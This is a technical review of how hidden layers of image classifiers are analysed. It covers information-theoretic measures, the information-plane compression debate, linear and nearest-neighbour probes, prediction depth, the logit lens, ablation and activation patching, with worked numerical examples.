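I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | T)

If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information. A smaller family of readers can leave more uncertainty but never less. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which holds as much information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption creates usable information, and a network layer can too, so the data processing inequality does not apply to usable information.

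In the XOR example, let V be the linear readers that convert their score into a probability. The best of them gives a probability of 50 per cent for every input, because any other weights raise the average loss. The input therefore contains zero bits of linearly usable information, while the hidden layer's output contains 1 bit. Zero bits is consistent with the 75 per cent accuracy, because accuracy does not depend on how much probability the reader gives to its one wrong answer.

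The result depends on the family of readers. A reader that may also use the product x₁x₂ can extract the full bit directly from the input. Xu and colleagues regard choosing the family explicitly as an advantage, and they prove that for simple families the estimation error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples. Training a linear probe on a layer is one way to obtain such an estimate. However, "usable" information is what readers in the chosen family can extract, and the network's later layers may use more or less than that.

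### The information-plane dispute

Before usable information was defined, researchers tried to describe learning with mutual information alone. They plotted each layer as a point on the information plane, which has I(X; T) on one axis and I(Y; T) on the other, and tracked how the point moved during training.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used a task small enough to enumerate every input: 4,096 equally likely patterns of 12 binary values, divided into two classes. Their fully connected networks had up to seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2. The units used tanh, an S-shaped function whose output levels off at −1 and 1. To compute the information, they sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins and counted the combinations.

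Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting points. The layers gained information about the class during the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the thousands of passes that followed. They called this second phase compression, attributed it to the randomness of the training procedure, and believed it largely explained why the networks did not overfit. If they were right, a trained deep layer would keep little information about the image beyond what is needed to predict its class.

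Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the result with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. They explained the difference using a single unit with output tanh(wx), where x follows a normal distribution. While the weight w is small, increasing it spreads the outputs over more bins, and the measured information rises. When w is very large, almost every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two end bins, so the measured information drops to about 1 bit. A ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive outputs keep spreading as w grows.

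They also found that networks trained without the random fluctuations could still compress, and that networks that did not compress could still perform well on new data. Their results supported part of the original idea. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about those inputs, but they did so while the networks were learning the class, not in a separate later phase.

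Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, identified a more basic problem. The tanh function never maps two different values to the same output, so for almost any choice of weights, a tanh layer keeps all 4,096 patterns distinct, even if the differences are tiny. The true I(X; T) therefore stays at 12 bits throughout training, and for continuous inputs it is infinite. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins small enough, the measured curves approached 12 bits. During training, the states of images from the same class move closer together until they share bins, and the earlier experiments had measured this clustering as a loss of information.

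One unit and four images are enough to show the effect. Suppose the unit's activations are 0.1 and 0.2 for two cats, and 0.8 and 0.9 for two dogs. The true amount of information in the activation is 2 bits about the image and 1 bit about the class.

| Bin width | Measured information about the image | Measured information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
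| 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

If the unit's activations were ten times as large and the next layer's weights a tenth as large, every logit would stay the same. But with bins of width 0.5, the measured information about the image would rise from 1 bit to 2.

Estimates can violate the data processing inequality. Geiger describes a network in which a layer of 12 units appeared to hold more information about the input than the two-unit layer before it, because 12 units allow more combinations of bins. He concludes that results from different estimators are not comparable, even when the plots have the same axis labels. He also finds that convolutional layers tend to behave like reversible functions on the images in a dataset at every stage of training, so a network can classify well without discarding information about the image that the class doesn't depend on.

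Noise inside the network makes the question meaningful, because it blurs small differences between states for the later layers too. Goldfeld and colleagues added random noise to every hidden unit of a small convolutional network for digits. The network made 51 errors on average with a noise level of 0.1, compared with 50 without noise, but 2,200 with a level of 0.5. In fully noisy networks, information about the input fell during training in some cases but not in others, and its changes always followed the degree of clustering. However, the number of samples needed to estimate this information reliably grows exponentially with the number of units.

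Later estimators did not settle whether layers compress information about the image. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the bins to each layer's activations and found that fixed bins had underestimated compression in ReLU networks. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) reduced each image and each state of a noisy network to four numbers before estimating, and found no clear large-scale compression phase. In a network without built-in noise, whether compression appears depends on the resolution the researcher chooses.

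### Class information in linear regions

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (October 2026) replaces the researcher's bins with a division that every ReLU network already contains. For a given input, each ReLU is on if its sum is positive and off otherwise. The input's region label, Π, lists which units are on and off in every layer up to the current one. Inputs with the same label form a linear region, where those layers act as a single linear function plus a constant. If the label covers every hidden layer, all images in a region have the same gradient map for a given logit.

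Splitting I(Y; Π, T) in two ways, as in the proof of the data processing inequality, gives

I(Y; T) = I(Y; Π) + I(Y; T | Π) − I(Y; Π | T)

The first term, the routing information, is the information about the class in the region label alone. The second is the class information that the layer state adds within a region. The third, the routing loss, is the class information that the region label contains but the layer state no longer does.

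Two small networks illustrate the terms. In the first network, the input x is 1 for one class and 2 for the other. The first layer computes t = ReLU(x), which is on for both classes, and the second layer computes ReLU(t − 1.5), which is on only for the class with input 2. In the second network, x is −1 for one class and 1 for the other. The first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the second layer adds them, which gives 1 for both classes.

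| Layer | Routing information | Within region | Routing loss | I(Y; T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First network, layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second network, layer 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first network, the routing information rises with depth while the class information in the layer state stays the same. In the second, the layer state has no information about the class, but the class can still be read from the region label, which records which first-layer units are on and off.

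Routing information can rise with depth without breaking the data processing inequality, because the region label records the route through the network and is not a function of the previous layer's state alone. The label at layer 3 includes the labels at layers 1 and 2, so labels become more detailed with depth. The image fully determines each label, so a label can never hold more class information than the image does.

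The study measured routing information in 75 small, fully connected networks by counting how often each class occurred in each region, using held-out data. It compared the results with three established estimators, including KSG, which uses the distances between neighbouring states. On MNIST digits, each reduced to ten numbers, the routing estimate rose from about 0.95 bits in the first layer to about 2.0 in the third, while the KSG estimate stayed between 2.7 and 2.8. On artificial points in seven classes, the KSG estimate fell from about 2.6 to 2.4 bits, and the routing estimate rose above it by the fifth layer.

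These opposite trends are compatible because KSG estimates I(Y; T) and the count estimates I(Y; Π). In the digit networks, the layer states contained class information that the region labels lacked, and this gap narrowed with depth. Part of the gap may also be due to KSG overestimating I(Y; T).

The other two estimators are harder to interpret. One sorted activations into eight bins per unit, and the other grouped the states into clusters. Both are meant to estimate I(Y; T), which cannot rise with depth, yet both estimates rose, as did the routing estimate. This is probably because they measure the state coarsely, so the class is easier to detect once the deeper layers have moved the classes apart. The rise would then reflect class information becoming more accessible, much as in the XOR example.

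The region count needs no bin width, but it fails when there are too many regions. If almost every image has its own region, the region identifies the image, and the estimate approaches H(Y) whatever the network has learned. In a control experiment, a network with three layers of 25 units was trained on shuffled labels. It classified only 15.9 per cent of new points correctly, yet its estimated information about the true classes was still 2.433 bits, out of a possible 2.639. With correct labels, the estimate for the same architecture was 2.535 bits. In a narrower network, shuffling reduced the estimate more, from 1.949 to 1.411 bits.

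Merging regions with nearly the same linear function lowered the inflated estimates in networks with 7 or 15 units per layer, but not in networks with 50. The method is not yet suitable for the convolutional and residual networks used on photographs, where nearly every image falls in its own region.

### Rebuilding a layer's input from its output

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026), Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi measured how well a linear reader can rebuild a convolutional layer's input from its output. This narrower question let them study networks of realistic size, and they tested nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

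At each layer, they took one input patch from each of 48,000 images, where a patch is everything that the layer's filters cover at one position. They computed the layer's output for that patch, fitted the reader on 40,000 of the pairs, and tested it on the rest. The score is the share of the patches' variance that the reader recovers:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt patches) / (variance of the patches)

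A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. Xu and colleagues had shown that usable information takes this form, apart from a scaling factor, when the readers are linear and the target is a list of numbers.

In layers with filters larger than one pixel, R² started near 1.0 in seven of the nine networks and ended between 0.1 and 0.4. It fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the final layer.

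Depth itself was not the best predictor. Input patches often vary in far fewer directions than they have numbers, so Spiridonov and colleagues counted the directions needed to cover 98 per cent of the variance and divided by the number of output channels. They call this ratio effective compression. Four layers at the same stage of ResNet-50 show why it matters. Each turns 1,152 input numbers into 128 outputs, but their scores differ widely:

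| Layer, in order of depth | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

One test separated the effect of training from that of the architecture by replacing the tested layer's weights with random ones, keeping the same input patches and fitting a new reader. The average difference between trained and random weights ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Trained weights did worse on average in 10 of 13 networks, including four trained on small images, but many of the differences were close to zero. Most of the decline with depth therefore does not come from filters that have learned to discard their input. Weights trained for reconstruction did better than both the original and the random weights in nearly every layer, so layers of the same width could have kept more.

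Small average differences can result from larger effects that cancel out. Spiridonov and colleagues copied one property of the trained weights at a time into the random ones. Copying the input and output directions that the weights connect raised R² in 11 of 13 networks. Copying the strengths of those connections lowered R² in all 13, and so did matching how often each unit is active. In ResNet-50, copying the directions changed R² by +0.035, copying the strengths by −0.021, and matching the activity by −0.022, while the overall difference between trained and random weights was only −0.003.

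Each layer's score is relative to its own input, so a high score deep in a network does not mean that much of the image survives. In the last layer of VGG16, R² was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100 (100 classes). Random weights in that layer produced nearly the same gap, so the gap came from the patches the layer received. Patches that vary in only a few directions are easy to rebuild, even if earlier layers have removed most of the image.

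A low score can also overstate how much information a layer loses. The reader receives the output at only one position, but with three-by-three filters that move one pixel at a time, most inputs contribute to nine positions. The whole layer may therefore keep information that a single position loses, which would fit Geiger's finding that convolutional layers are nearly reversible on a dataset. More powerful readers also recovered more information from the layers with a real bottleneck.

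R² also ranks layers differently from mutual information. In a simplified model of one early layer, with a little noise added, the trained filters preserved 206 bits of information about the input, while random filters preserved 261. In two later layers, the trained filters again preserved less information than random filters but allowed better reconstruction when the noise was low. R² gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most, while mutual information also counts directions in which it varies little.

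The class may depend on those low-variance directions. Suppose a layer receives two independent numbers, one with a variance of 100 and one with a variance of 1, and only the second depends on the class. A layer that passes on only the first number has an R² of 0.99 but no class information, while one that passes on only the second has an R² of 0.01 and all the class information.

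## At which layer the class can be read out

To find the layer at which the class becomes readable, researchers try to predict the class from each layer's state. Three methods are common. A linear probe is a small classifier trained on the layer's state, a nearest-neighbour probe compares the state with those of training images, and the logit lens applies the network's own final layer to an earlier state. These methods can give very different results for the same network because each requires the class information in a different form.

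### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, freeze the trained network, run images through it and collect the state h of one layer. They then train a classifier for that layer alone:

probe: p = softmax(W · h + b)

Training the probe does not change the network, because it uses the true labels to adjust only W and b. The probe's error on new images shows how well a weighted sum of the activations can separate the classes. This is close to measuring linearly usable information, which, unlike mutual information, can increase with depth.

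The table shows the probe error at several places in a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

| Probe position | Numbers per image | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 3 | 0.99 |
| Block 1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| Block 7 | 512 | 0.76 |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| Block 16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

The error fell at almost every block, although the training loss rewards separability only at the output. Part of this trend comes from the set-up. Alain and Bengio kept the probes small by pooling each channel over all positions, so the pixel probe received only three numbers per image, and its error is a poor guide to what a linear probe could extract from the full image. Later probes also received more numbers than earlier ones, but this cannot explain the whole trend. The error hardly changed when the width doubled between blocks 7 and 8, and it fell from 0.77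 to 0.51 between blocks 8 and 13, where the width stayed the same.

Too many inputs cause the opposite problem. The first layers of Inception v3 have a few million activations, and a linear probe with more inputs than training images can usually fit any labels, even random ones. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) found that a linear probe on VGG16 could separate all the CIFAR-10 training images after the first convolution. Only the probe's accuracy on new images can show whether it has found the class or memorised the examples. Alain and Bengio therefore limited the number of inputs, for example by keeping 1,000 random activations per layer in Inception v3.

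Probes can become more accurate with depth even in an untrained network. In a small MNIST network with random weights, the probe error fell from 8 per cent at the input to 2 per cent in later layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. To attribute an improvement to training, researchers need to compare the same layer with trained and random weights.

Later studies found that how well the class can be read out often stops improving before the last layer. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) reports that in networks trained on CIFAR-10, probes on an intermediate layer reach 95 to 98 per cent of the network's final accuracy. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, mainly compress the states. In *Differentiable Kernel Ridge Regression for Deep Learning Pipelines* (2026), intermediate layers of a VGG-19 and a vision transformer tended to give better results on CIFAR-10 than the final layer.

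Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision transformers and 18 image collections. They probed eight places inside each transformer block. Probes read the class most accurately from the activations inside the block's feed-forward network in 64.8 per cent of the 270 combinations of network and collection, and from the block's output in only 5.9 per cent. These activations usually outnumber the values in the block's output, so part of their advantage may come from the larger probes. Odonnat and colleagues also chose the best place by its test accuracy, which makes it look better than it would on new data. The best layer depends on the images as well as the network. When they trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones, the best layer moved earlier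 as the corruption became more severe.

### Nearest-neighbour probes and prediction depth

Baldock and colleagues used a k-nearest-neighbour probe, which has no weights to train. The probe stores the states of all training images at one layer. For a new image, it finds the k stored states closest to the image's state and returns the most common label among them. They set k = 30 and placed probes at the input, after successive layers or blocks, and after the final softmax.

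Let cₘ be the class returned by probe m, with m = 0 at the input, and let ĉ be the network's final class. The prediction depth of an image is

the smallest l for which cₘ = ĉ at every m ≥ l

Suppose a network with six layers classifies a photograph as "bird", and the 30 neighbours at each layer have the following labels:

| Probe | Bird | Aeroplane | Other | Class returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
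| 0 (input) | 8 | 17 | 5 | Aeroplane |
| 1 | 11 | 14 | 5 | Aeroplane |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | 4 | Bird |
| 3 | 13 | 15 | 2 | Aeroplane |
| 4 | 19 | 11 | 0 | Bird |
| 5 | 26 | 4 | 0 | Bird |
| 6 (softmax) | 30 | 0 | 0 | Bird |

The prediction depth is 4. Probe 2 already returns "bird", but probe 3 does not, and the definition requires every later probe to return "bird" too. If two of the aeroplanes at layer 3 had been birds, the vote there would have been 15 to 13 for "bird" and the depth would have been 2. The depth does not depend on the true label, so it would still be 4 if the photograph actually showed an aeroplane and the prediction were wrong.

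Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks for each combination of three architectures and four image collections. Images with a low prediction depth were typical examples of their class, and those with the highest depths were confusing or mislabelled. The average depth in an 18-layer ResNet was lowest for Fashion MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Depths were consistent across random starting points and architectures. They agreed more closely between the two convolutional architectures than between VGG16 and the architecture without convolutions.

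Predictions with a low depth were more often correct, and other networks were more likely to share them. An image's depth in one network predicted how strongly 24 others agreed on its class. Images with a low depth also tended to have a large margin between the top two logits (a correlation of −0.70 for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with the margin on a logarithmic scale). To test this link, Baldock and colleagues changed the loss and the training procedure so that they did not encourage large margins. The average margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the classes formed clusters only in the last layers. But accuracy also fell from 87.6 to 69.5 per cent, so the smaller margin may not be the only reason the clusters formed late.

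A network can misclassify an image even at a low depth. Baldock and colleagues identified images that look like members of another class, and networks classify these early, consistently and almost always wrongly. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova, 2025) describes a photograph of a truck without a cabin that people found easy to label but VGG16 classified as a ship at a very low depth.

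The correct class can also be readable in an early layer even when the network's final answer is wrong. For 100 selected CIFAR-10 images, the probe at layer 4 was 98 per cent accurate, while the full network was 25 per cent accurate. The selection explains part of this gap. These images had a low depth when they were in the training set, so early probes tended to agree with their true label, and a high depth when they were not, so early probes tended to disagree with the network's final answer. The result shows that such images exist, but not that stopping at layer 4 would improve accuracy in general.

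Nearest-neighbour probes place stricter requirements than linear probes on how a layer arranges the classes. Suppose one activation separates the classes and hundreds of others vary independently of them. A linear probe can put all its weight on the useful activation, but the others dominate the distances that determine the nearest neighbours. Prediction depth therefore measures the layer by which images of the same class have moved close together, which can come well after the layer where a linear probe can first separate the classes.

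### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from research on language models and requires no training. It takes a token's state after layer l and passes it straight to the network's final classifier, called the head:

lens at layer l = head(tₗ)

Here tₗ is the token's state, usually after the network's final normalisation step. The method suits transformers because each layer adds its result to the token and leaves the token's size unchanged. In most convolutional networks, the states differ in size between layers, so the head does not fit the earlier ones. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out that the lens in effect assumes that all later layers add nothing. The tuned lens, a trained alternative, fits a linear map plus a constant at each layer to predict the network's final output, whereas Alain and Bengio's probes are trained to predict the true label.

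Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the head to the class token and every patch token in seven vision transformers. They scored each token by the rank it gave the correct class:

identifiability = 1 − rank / number of classes

The top class has rank 0 and therefore a score of 1. The average score rose with depth for both kinds of token in all seven networks. In the last block, the correct class ranked first in 52 to 90 per cent of patch tokens, depending on the network. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between the patch tokens of one network, this share fell from 60.73 to 0.12 per cent, so the patches need information from each other to form a readable class. In the same network, the correct class ranked first in 56 per cent of background patches and 72 per cent of object patches, so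 a high lens reading for a patch is weak evidence that the object is there.

In this network, the head ranked the correct class first for at least one patch token in 95.58 per cent of images, but the network classified only 81.71 per cent of images correctly. The correct class could therefore be read out from a patch token in some misclassified images. The test is lenient because each image has 49 patch tokens and only one needs to be right.

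Lens readings of patch tokens also depend on how the network was trained. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, measured how often the correct class had a higher average logit on the object than on the background. It did in 98.4 per cent of images for a standard ViT-B/16, but in only 6.4 per cent for the same architecture trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours weights around which the loss changes little. Of the 25 classifiers they tested, all of them accurate, 19 usually gave the object the higher logit, four usually gave it to the background, and two had no clear tendency.

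Two networks can make the same decision even though the lens gives the same patch opposite scores. In one network, for example, an elephant patch has the value +1 in the direction that the head reads as "elephant", and attention adds that value to the class token. In another, the patch has the value −1, and attention multiplies it by −1 before adding it, so the class token gains +1 in both networks. Schaffer and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can implement the best possible classification rule in infinitely many ways, some with readings that match the object and others with reversed readings. In most vision transformers, training applies the head only to the class token, so patch tokens don't have to encode classes in the same way.

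### Reading a network before and after fine-tuning

The class token is a safer place to apply the lens, because the head was trained on its final state. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used the lens this way in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* to study how fine-tuning changes a ViT-B/16. They fine-tuned the network on ordinary blur and noise, not on deliberate attacks as the title suggests. For each corruption, they used 10,000 ImageNet photographs at each of three strengths.

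Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9 to 75.3 per cent but hardly affected accuracy on noisy images. Measured with the lens, the correct class had about the same probability in the early layers of all versions of the network. In the middle to late layers, its probability was higher in the networks tuned on the strongest corruption. In these networks, the correct class also became the top-ranked class at an earlier layer, on average, than in the original network. This shift was larger for blur than for noise.

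This average covers only images for which the correct class ranked first at some layer, and it counts the first such layer even if the class no longer ranks first at a later one. In the bird example above, this rule would give layer 2, whereas prediction depth gives layer 4. The correct class may appear earlier because fine-tuning helped the network recognise blurred objects sooner, or because it put information that was already there into a form the head can read. The lens cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a probe trained on each layer could.

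### The jet classifier

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rai and Ganguly, 2026) makes this comparison on a small transformer that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from a collider, by whether a top quark produced them. Its tokens represent particles instead of image patches. They pass through four particle layers, and then two class blocks gather their information into a class token.

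Rai and Ganguly applied the lens to the average of the particle tokens and, in the class blocks, to the class token. They also trained a separate linear probe at each layer. The scores are AUCs (or AUROCs), the chance that a random top-quark jet scores higher than a random background jet.

| Layer | Logit lens | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.575 | 0.918 |
| Particle layer 1 | 0.366 | 0.971 |
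| Particle layer 2 | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| Particle layer 3 | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| Particle layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.977 |
| Class block 1 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Class block 2 | 0.979 | 0.978 |

The particle tokens already carry class information before the first class block, even though the lens gives an AUC of only 0.111 there. Without class information, the AUC would be 0.5. At 0.111, the head ranks most pairs of jets the wrong way round, and reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.889. The data processing inequality leads to the same conclusion, since the class block can get information about the class only from the particle tokens. The jump in AUC to 0.973 in the first class block therefore does not by itself show that the network makes its whole decision there.

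This information was readable much earlier, since the probes reached 0.971 after the first particle layer and hardly improved at later layers. Overfitting is unlikely to explain this, because each probe had only 128 inputs, and Rai and Ganguly trained it on 7,000 jets and tested it on 3,000 others.

They describe what the first class block does as a "basis rotation". Suppose the layer state is (y, 0), where y is +1 for a top quark and −1 for background, and the head reads only the second number. The lens reading then contains no information about the class, although a probe can read y perfectly. If the next layer turns the state into (0, y), the lens reading becomes perfect without any new information. If the next layer had produced (0, −y) instead, the lens would have ranked every pair of top quark and background backwards. The real block is more complicated than a rotation, but the example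 shows how the lens score can jump while the probe score stays the same.

Other tests showed that the later particle layers still contribute after the probe score has levelled off. Rai and Ganguly switched off attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. With six of the 16 heads in the particle layers left on, the AUC was 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full network. One of the six was in the fourth particle layer, and adding it to the most important head raised the AUC from 0.868 to 0.892. Eight of 200 random sets did at least as well as these six heads.

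They also trained probes to predict physical properties of the jets. A top quark typically decays into three parts, but the probes predicted measures of two-part structure better (R² up to 0.945) than measures of three-part structure (up to 0.804). They suggest that the network mainly recognises the W boson, a particle produced in the decay that itself splits in two. The probe results do not show that the network uses either property. The layer readings come from one small network, although four others trained from different starting points had nearly the same accuracy.

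### What "the layer where the decision is made" can mean

Strictly speaking, a network decides only at the output, where it computes the logits. Any claim that it decides at an earlier layer depends on the method used to read out the class from that layer.

For a linear probe, the layer at which the class can be read out can mean the first layer where the probe is about as accurate as the full network. In the jet classifier, this is the first particle layer. A weighted sum of that layer's activations would be enough to classify most jets, but the network does not necessarily compute that sum. Probe accuracy is also averaged over many inputs, so it does not show when the network settles on a class for any one of them.

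Prediction depth applies to a single image and gives the layer from which the image's nearest neighbours consistently favour the network's final class. Later layers may still change the margin, and they must convert the state into a form the head can use.

The logit lens applies the network's own head to a layer's output, skipping the remaining layers. The decision layer is the first layer where this returns the final class and after which the result stays the same. For most jets in the jet classifier, this is the first class block. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the lens for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked answer, and that the network may rely on information that never appears at the top of the ranking.

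The tokens from which a probe can best read the class are not necessarily the ones the network relies on for its decision. Vilas and colleagues trained linear probes on every token of a vision transformer, and in some layers these were more accurate than the lens. When they removed tokens in order of probe score, however, the scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the network's decision. A ranking based on the lens did much better, but it used the gradient of the class token's reading with respect to attention, which already reflects how tokens influence the class token. The comparison therefore does not show that plain lens readings would have done better than the probes.

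## Which hidden information the decision uses

A layer may contain a feature that a probe can decode perfectly but that later layers do not use. Probes and measures of information show only what is present in a layer's state. To find out what the decision uses, researchers intervene by changing the state during the forward pass, then observe the output.

### A readable unit with no effect

Suppose a layer has two units, and both equal +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. The margin between the logits for "cat" and "dog" is

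margin = 2h₁ + 0 · h₂

A probe trained on h₂ alone is 100 per cent accurate. But the outgoing weight of h₂ is zero, so no value of h₂ can change the decision. Copying one unit at a time from a dog image into the state of a cat image reveals the difference:

| State for the cat image | (h₁, h₂) | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 1) | 2 | Cat |
| h₂ copied from the dog | (1, −1) | 2 | Cat |
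| h₁ copied from the dog | (−1, 1) | −2 | Dog |

The two units always have equal values on real images, so mutual information, usable information and every kind of probe give them the same score. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a similar example, a network that adds three numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two, but only the unit that holds the total has a non-zero outgoing weight.

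Trained networks also keep features they barely use. When shape and texture conflict, networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture. Yet *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers identified shape more accurately than texture (77.9 against 65.6 per cent). In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), networks learned to classify one property, such as shape, while other properties varied independently of it. Training made probes less accurate at identifying the other properties, but they still did better than chance.

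A unit can also matter without being readable, like the suppressor x₂ in the classifier x₁ − x₂.

### Ablation

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces part of a layer state with a fixed value. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) switched off one channel at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a channel that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent for "youth hostel" and 15 per cent for "bedroom". Removing a channel can therefore have little effect on overall accuracy even when a few classes depend on it.

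When Zhou and colleagues removed the ten channels that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by more than 40 per cent on average. Removing random sets of channels, as a control, made almost no difference. Part of this contrast arises because they chose the ten channels for the damage that removing them caused.

The replacement value matters here, as the fill does in pixel removal tests. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average.

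### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a state with values from another image instead of a fixed value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure for language models. For an image classifier, the steps are:

1. Choose two images that differ in one respect and that the network classifies differently.
2. Run the source image and save the state of one layer.
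3. Run the target image up to the same layer.
4. Overwrite part of its state, such as one channel or token, with the saved values.
5. Finish the forward pass, and record the winning class and the margin.
6. Repeat for other parts and layers.

The choice of images determines what the experiment can find. If both images show a dog on grass, patching cannot reveal a unit that detects grass. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the output by the margin, partly because the margin can detect components that count against the answer.

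The direction of copying also matters. Suppose units A and B are both 1 for a clean image and both 0 for a corrupted one, and the output is either A AND B or A OR B. The table shows what happens when only A is copied.

| Rule | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output stays 0 | Output falls to 0 |
| OR | Output rises to 1 | Output stays 1 |

Copying A's activation from the clean run to the corrupted run tests whether A is sufficient to restore the output, and copying it from the corrupted run to the clean run tests whether A is necessary. Under OR, as with the two headlights, either unit is enough alone, so the test for necessity misses both. Something similar happens in language models when backup components take over from an ablated one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost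 effect.

### Readable and effective tokens in a counting network

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with patching in a 12-layer vision transformer fine-tuned to count between one and ten black shapes, each aligned with the patch grid. They made pairs of images by removing one or more shapes from an original. They then copied single tokens between the model's runs on the two images in a pair, and trained linear probes to read the count from the same kinds of token.

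| Token and depth | Probe accuracy for the count | Does patching change the predicted count? |
|---|---|---|
| Object patch, early layers | Low | Yes |
| Object patch, middle layers | Rising, but still imprecise | Yes |
| Object patch, final layers | Above 90% | No |
| Class token, middle layers | Above 90% | No |
| Class token, final layers | Above 90% | Yes |

In the middle layers, Huang and Chang copied the token of one square from an image with two objects onto the same square in an image with one object. The predicted count changed from one to two, although the token still represented a single square. In images with three or four objects, copying one token never restored the full count.

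The architecture explains part of the result for the final layers. After the last attention layer, information in a patch token can no longer reach the class token, so it cannot affect the output even if a probe can read it. In the middle layers, the class token already contains the count, but later attention layers keep adding information from the target image's patches. Patching the class token there may fail because this added information outweighs the copied values, not because the network ignores the class token. The study covers one network and 20 pairs of artificial images.

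Evidence can therefore move away from where it started. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) tests for this in image classifiers by checking, at each layer, whether removing a visual cue at its original location still removes its effect on the decision.

### States that no image produces

The main hazard of any intervention is that the changed state may be unlike any state a real image produces. The network's response is then weak evidence of how it normally works. Even copying a single number from one state to another can cause this. If the natural states of a class fill a circle of radius r centred at the origin, then (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge, but copying the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which lies outside.

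Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which such a state produces the expected answer for the wrong reason. A state of four numbers feeds three hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The network answers "A" if their sum is positive. Each class has two natural states. A common intervention adds the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a state of class B:

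| State | Hidden units | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First B state after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The decision changes to "A", as a researcher would hope, but only because of h₃, which is zero for all four natural states. Moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), returns the sum to zero.

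An unnatural state is not a problem if the change lies entirely in directions that the later layers ignore, because the output stays the same. Grant and colleagues suggest reporting how far the patched states are from natural ones, checking which ReLUs switch on, and projecting the states back towards the natural ones.

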